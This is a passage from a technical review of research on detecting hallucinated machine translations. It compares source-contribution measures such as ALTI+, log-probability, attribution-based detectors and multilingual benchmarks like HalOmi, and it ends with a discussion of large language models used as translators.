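The effect can be estimated for log-probability, one of the ten methods. At 90% recall, log-probability flags about 340 translations in the dataset, including about 236 false alarms, or 7.2% of the translations it should not flag. The dataset also contains 500 translations that Guerreiro and colleagues chose for their low log-probability, all from the worst 0.4% of the 1.3 million. Because the 90%-recall threshold flags fewer than 500 translations, it must be stricter than that 0.4% cut-off, and it would flag at most about 5,000 of the full 1.3 million. The false-alarm rate in ordinary output is thus below 0.4%, and precision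 is at least 2%, compared with about 0.1% if the 7.2% rate held everywhere.

This also makes the comparison with ALTI+ unfair. Guerreiro and colleagues filled the dataset partly with translations that had poor log-probability scores, many of which are correct. They didn't use ALTI+ to select translations, so the dataset has few correct ones that only ALTI+ would flag. If ALTI+ had a false-alarm rate of 1.6% in ordinary output, it would raise at least four times as many false alarms there as log-probability. Its true rate is probably much lower, but checking this would require running it on a random sample of the 1.3 million translations.

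The 90% recall may also be optimistic, because it refers only to hallucinations that one of the ten methods had already found.

### Partly detached translations

The source contributions of strongly detached hallucinations form two separate peaks. Some of these outputs score as low as fully detached ones, while others score about the same as translations with lesser errors, whose scores are much like those of correct translations. Log-probability shows the same two peaks.

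Averaging over the whole output explains part of this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hallucinated token has a source contribution of 0.2 and a correctly translated one has 0.6. A ten-token output averages 0.20 if every token is hallucinated, 0.36 if six are, and 0.48 if three are. If correct translations in the same language pair average between 0.45 and 0.65, the output with three hallucinated tokens can't be told apart from them by its average. Dale's team point out that the average is most useful when all or most of the tokens are hallucinated.

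However, averaging alone should produce a continuous range of scores, so the two peaks suggest two kinds of output in the category. When a complaint about ticket prices became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, keeping only the city, the decoder may have hardly used the source. In other cases, it may have translated most of the sentence normally and gone wrong in one part. Dale and colleagues leave open whether the peaks reflect real differences in detachment or only the proportion of hallucinated tokens. Inconsistent labels could also contribute, since the two translators often disagreed about strong detachment and another reader might have labelled some of these outputs "fully detached".

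### Choosing the translation that draws most on the source

The detection results compare translations of different German sentences, some of which are harder to translate than others. Dale and colleagues control for this in a second experiment by comparing several translations of the same sentence. They translated each source sentence ten times with Monte Carlo dropout, chose the translation with the highest source contribution, and evaluated the results with COMET.

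For the fully detached hallucinations, choosing translations by source contribution raised the average COMET score from −1.23 to −0.17, compared with −0.21 for COMET-QE and −0.07 for LaBSE. For translations that were already correct, choosing by source contribution lowered the score slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, while COMET-QE raised it to 0.35. Source contribution helps avoid hallucinations but is a poor way to choose the best of several reasonable translations.

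Three annotators then judged translations of 200 sentences, 55% of which the model had originally hallucinated. They didn't know which method had chosen each translation. Correct translations rose from 20% to 49% with ALTI+, 54% with COMET-QE and 56% with LaBSE. All three methods cut the share of hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and the difference between ALTI+ and COMET-QE was not statistically significant.

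Picking one of the ten new versions at random would have produced some of that improvement, because many of them were already good, and the experiment doesn't include a random choice for comparison. But selecting by source contribution matched COMET-QE, a strong competitor, which is hard to explain unless versions with a higher source contribution are less likely to be hallucinations. This supports the weak version of the language-model hypothesis, since the source sentence is the same for every version and can't account for the difference.

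### Contribution patterns on unaltered text

In an LRP analysis, hallucinations provoked by damaged sources relied on a few source tokens and kept relying on the same ones. Xu and colleagues used these patterns to build a detector and tested it on natural hallucinations. The detector is a neural network with fewer than 400 parameters that takes as input the normalised contributions of the first and last few source tokens and staticity scores for several segment lengths. They trained it on about 1,000 good and hallucinated translations, and produced the hallucinations by damaging the source.

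Xu's team tested their translation models on text unlike the news data they had trained them on. The English–Chinese model translated transcripts of TED talks, and the German–English model translated European Union legislation. The team picked mostly outputs with poor automatic scores and added 50 random ones. Three bilingual annotators labelled an output as detached if large segments were unrelated to the source, a label that covers both fully and strongly detached hallucinations. They labelled 111 of the 408 Chinese outputs and 189 of the 423 English outputs as detached.

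The table gives the AUROC and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number and is high only when both are.

| Detector | German–English F1 | German–English AUROC | English–Chinese F1 | English–Chinese AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns from LRP | 81.2 | 91.4 | 86.4 | 96.5 |
| Patterns from attention | 67.4 | 70.1 | 47.7 | 68.6 |
| Translation model's probability | 6.2 | 37.7 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
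| COMET-QE | 71.8 | 82.4 | 48.9 | 89.4 |
| XLM-R, trained on artificial errors | 33.8 | 45.6 | 88.6 | 93.3 |

The patterns that LRP found in provoked hallucinations therefore also appear in natural ones, and staticity matters most for detecting them. Without the staticity inputs, the AUROC fell to 76.6 for German–English and 80.0 for English–Chinese. Removing the contributions of the first and last tokens barely changed the AUROC. The same patterns calculated from attention weights worked much less well, as expected if attention often goes to tokens that contribute little.

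None of the detector's inputs measures the source's total contribution, and the researchers traced contributions through only the ten most recent target tokens to save computation. The detector's success therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the low source contribution measured with ALTI+.

The model's own log-probability detected hallucinations worse than guessing on one German–English dataset, but it was a good detector on the other. Xu and colleagues inspected outputs and found that the model could give low scores to faithful translations with rare words and high scores to hallucinations made of common words. Legislation is full of rare words and of standard phrases that a model can continue confidently. On such text, a decoder acting as a language model might well be more certain than one having difficulty translating it properly.

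These hallucinations may also differ in kind from the ones about hotel staff. In one example, a German sentence on the right to choose one's profession became "THE PRIVACY OF ANY OTHER CLAIM" followed by garbled phrases about training and employment. The output is hardly fluent, and it keeps some of the topic. The German was entirely in capitals, as was the source of another example in the paper. Byte-pair encoding splits capitalised words into unusual pieces, much as it does misspelled ones, so a natural input in capitals partly resembles a damaged one.

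The second example in capitals is a hallucination that the detector missed. Xu and colleagues attribute such misses to long stretches of rare or unseen words, which the model mistranslates without behaving unusually during decoding. This would parallel the explanation suggested for the provoked Chinese hallucinations, in which the decoder uses the source as much as usual but the source vectors are misleading.

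They also tested the detectors on 10,000 ordinary English news sentences and checked the 20 translations that each rated worst. Nine of the LRP detector's 20 were hallucinations. Precision was much higher when two detectors had to agree. When LRP and XLM-R each flagged 1% of the output, they agreed on 12 translations, of which ten (83%) were hallucinations. At least ten hallucinations in 10,000 is a much higher rate than one in 11,000, probably because the label is broader and the English–Chinese model is different. This test measures precision more realistically than the calculation from the labelled dataset, but it doesn't show how many hallucinations both detectors missed.

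### Diffuse attributions in Romanian–English

Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the pattern within the source. They studied a Romanian–English Transformer trained on noisy data. Human judges had already scored its translations for quality from 0 to 100. They treated the 567 translations that scored below 25 as hallucinations and the 3,134 that scored above 85 as correct. No annotator had labelled the low-scoring translations as hallucinations, but a manual check of a sample found clear detached and repetitive hallucinations.

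Their attribution method, Integrated Gradients, compares the real input with an uninformative baseline, here a source made of padding and an empty prefix. If $F$ is the model's output, $x_i$ an input value and $x'_i$ its baseline value, the attribution is

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

The integral averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the real input instead of taking it at a single point. Tang's team then calculated the entropy of the attributions over the source tokens at each step.

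| | Correct translations | Low-scoring translations |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over source tokens | 3.51 ± 0.52 | 3.91 ± 0.50 |
| Entropy over prefix tokens | 1.73 ± 0.99 | 2.47 ± 1.15 |

If the unit is bits, 3.51 corresponds to an even spread over 11 source tokens and 3.91 to one over 15. The difference is real but modest. If the scores are bell-shaped, a random low-scoring translation would have the higher source entropy about 71% of the time, well short of the near-perfect separation that ALTI+ achieved on fully detached outputs. Sentence length could explain part of the difference, because a longer source allows a higher entropy. The table doesn't compare the source's total share with the prefix's, so it doesn't test whether source contribution is low.

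Voita and colleagues also found high entropy after random prefixes. This finding is compatible with the concentrated patterns that Xu and colleagues found, because entropy is measured at a single step and those patterns cover the whole output.

High entropy is harder to reconcile with attention maps in which nearly every output token has its largest weight on the same source token. The two are compatible if that token contributes almost nothing and the little that the decoder takes from the source comes from many other tokens.

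Tang and colleagues then penalised diffuse attributions in training. They fine-tuned one copy of the model with the source entropy added to the usual training loss at a weight of 5, and a second copy with the usual loss alone. No human translations were available, so they translated the English output back into Romanian with Google Translate and compared it with the original using BLEU. For the sentences that had been translated worst, the score was 24.5 with the penalty and 10.7 without it.

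The score for sentences that had been translated well also rose, from 35.3 to 44.9. This gain is nearly as large in points, so the penalty seems to make the model follow the source more closely in general instead of repairing a fault specific to hallucination. Back-translation also favours literal wording. The result is useful for the hypothesis because it shows that training can change how a decoder distributes its use of the source, and that translations of unrelated content become less common when it does.

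Words the model had never seen caused much of its trouble. Source sentences with at least one unknown token tended to have the lowest quality scores. When Tang's team inserted an unknown token into 200 sentences that the model had translated well, quality fell sharply, especially when the token was near the beginning. Inserting a common Romanian word in the same places lowered quality much less, and an Estonian–English model was more robust to both kinds of insertion.

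### Eighteen translation directions

Testing whether low source contribution is a general sign of hallucination requires results from more than one language pair. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) contains translations in 18 directions from the smallest version of Meta's multilingual model NLLB-200, which has 600 million parameters. It pairs English in both directions with five languages that have plentiful training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three that have little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). It also includes Spanish–Yoruba, a pair absent from the model's training data. Some of the text was clean, and some came from sources such as Wikipedia discussion pages.

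Professional translators marked each unsupported word and graded each translation by severity. In the most severe grade, all but one or two words are hallucinated. One German fragment about "only verified documents" was translated as "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying."

The results did not confirm the advantage of ALTI+. Averaged over the translation directions, log-probability was the most stable detector that uses only the translation model. Dale and colleagues attribute the earlier success of ALTI+ to tests on only one language pair.

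A difference in how the two studies selected their data offers another explanation. HalOmi used both ALTI+ and log-probability, among other detectors, to choose translations for annotation, so its data contains examples that score badly on each. The German–English data had been selected with log-probability but without ALTI+, which favoured ALTI+, so the comparison on HalOmi is fairer.

The score also differs, because it measures how often a detector ranks a more severe hallucination above a less severe one or above a translation without hallucinations, and combines all grades in one number. On the German–English data, ALTI+ was no better than log-probability when all hallucinations counted together, so a similar result here isn't surprising. HalOmi would overturn the finding about full detachment only if ALTI+ also failed on the most severe grade, and it has little data for testing that.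 *OTTAWA* (2024), which uses HalOmi to test a detector based on word alignment, reports 2,865 translations, with 145 to 197 per direction. In some directions only about 1% are full hallucinations, which is one or two cases.

The scores of a few English–Spanish translations, chosen by the researchers as examples, show how the two measures can differ:

| English source | Spanish output | Source contribution | Log-probability |
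|---|---|---|---|
| "Kemet." | The same name, correct | 0.69 | −2.76 |
| ":::Jeez." | "Dios mío.", correct | 0.58 | −1.99 |
| "Bye," | "Hasta luego, amigo", with "friend" added | 0.58 | −2.58 |
| ":Oh" | "Why don't you do it?" in Spanish | 0.37 | −2.18 |
| A date and time | A sentence about a bill on social security | 0.23 | −2.40 |

The correct copy of "Kemet" has a worse log-probability than the sentence about social security, but source contribution clearly separates the two. Source contribution does not detect the added "friend", since it is the same for that translation as for the correct "Dios mío." Even in the last row, the source accounts for 23% of the total contribution, though some of that may come from the language tag or EOS.

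When the researchers scored each word separately instead of averaging over the whole output, ALTI+ detected hallucinated words better than log-probability did. Hallucinated words thus tend to have a lower source contribution than supported ones, even in translations that aren't fully detached. Part of the signal may reflect position, because ALTI+ is more sensitive to the ends of sentences, where source contribution usually falls in good translations too. Log-probability is more sensitive to the beginnings, and combining the two methods worked noticeably better than using either one.

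Dale and colleagues also scored each word by subtracting its log-probability given an empty source from its log-probability given the real source. This is the same log-ratio used for language-model mode, but with an empty sentence instead of an unrelated one. For languages with plentiful data, it detected hallucinated words better than ordinary log-probability. This is direct evidence from natural hallucinations that the source makes less difference to unsupported words, and it doesn't depend on any attribution method. An empty source is an unusual input, so some of the change may come from disrupting the network, but that should affect supported words as well.

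The attention-based optimal transport detector, which had worked well on fully detached German–English outputs, performed close to chance on HalOmi's hallucinations. The researchers suggest this is because NLLB gives a large share of its attention to EOS. But leaving EOS out of the calculation made no significant difference, so something else must also be wrong.

### Languages with little training data

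Ferrando and colleagues found that in M2M-100, source contribution is much lower for translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish. French and Spanish have more than 100 million training sentence pairs each, while Zulu and Xhosa have fewer than 1 million.

HalOmi's hallucination rates fit this pattern. NLLB hallucinated more when translating from English than into it for the three languages with little data, but more when translating into English for the five with plentiful data. The models and languages differ, so the match is only suggestive, but lower source contribution and more frequent hallucination seem to go together when the model knows the target language poorly.

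A threshold for source contribution makes sense only within one language pair, so setting one for such languages requires good translations in the same direction, which are scarce.

Hallucinations were generally harder to detect in languages with little data, where the best score in HalOmi was 0.79, compared with 0.89 for translation directions with plentiful data. Scores fell more for detectors that use outside models than for those based on the translation model itself. XNLI, one of the best detectors for German–English, fell close to chance. The exception was BLASER 2.0-QE, a quality estimator built on multilingual sentence vectors, which outperformed the rest. An internal measure such as source contribution is therefore useful for languages that most outside tools handle poorly, although log-probability was at least as reliable on average.

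### Large language models as translators

In a large language model, the source and the prefix appear in one sequence with the instruction and any example translations. An attribution method can still divide a prediction among the tokens, but the shares of the source and the prefix no longer add up to 1.

This makes the source's share depend on the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attributes 0.45 of a prediction to the source, 0.15 to the instruction and 0.40 to the prefix. Adding three example translations might take up 0.30 of the total and reduce the other shares in proportion, so the source would fall to about 0.32 even though the model used it as before. Dividing the source's share by the sum for source and prefix gives 0.53 in both cases and would be a fairer comparison with the encoder–decoder results. Even then, the next word could come from an example translation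 with similar wording, rather than from the source or from simply continuing the prefix.

*Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, a paper from the translation company Language Weaver, searched low-scoring translations by language models in a 2024 evaluation campaign for unsupported text. Most of what it classed as detached was refusals to translate or explanations of a translation. One model responded to a profane complaint about OneDrive by apologising and offering to translate a politer version. Another, given "1/3", commented that a fraction needs no translation and then gave a Japanese version.

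Like ChatGPT's reply about Vietnamese, such a refusal is detached only in content, because the profanity in the source triggered it. After its first words, though, the apology is largely a set phrase that the model could complete without the source. Source contribution would probably be high at the start and low afterwards, and its average over the output might match that of a hallucination about hotel staff, even though the two would need quite different fixes.

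Additions of one or two words that fit the context are at the other extreme. In one English-to-Dutch example, the source mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the translation adds that the programme is North Korea's. The model added two of the Dutch sentence's 20 words. If added words had a source contribution of 0.2 and the others 0.6, as in the earlier invented case, the average would fall only from 0.60 to 0.56. The model also probably inferred the country from the words about missiles, so even the added words may depend heavily on the source. A reader can reasonably object to the addition, but low use of the source probably doesn't explain it.

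The researchers had no access to the internals of the models whose output they checked, so they couldn't measure attention or source contribution. They used a separate tool to align the words of the source and the translation, then flagged any run of two or three words in the translation with no counterpart in the source. This check works on output from any model, but like human review, it shows only whether the content matches the source.
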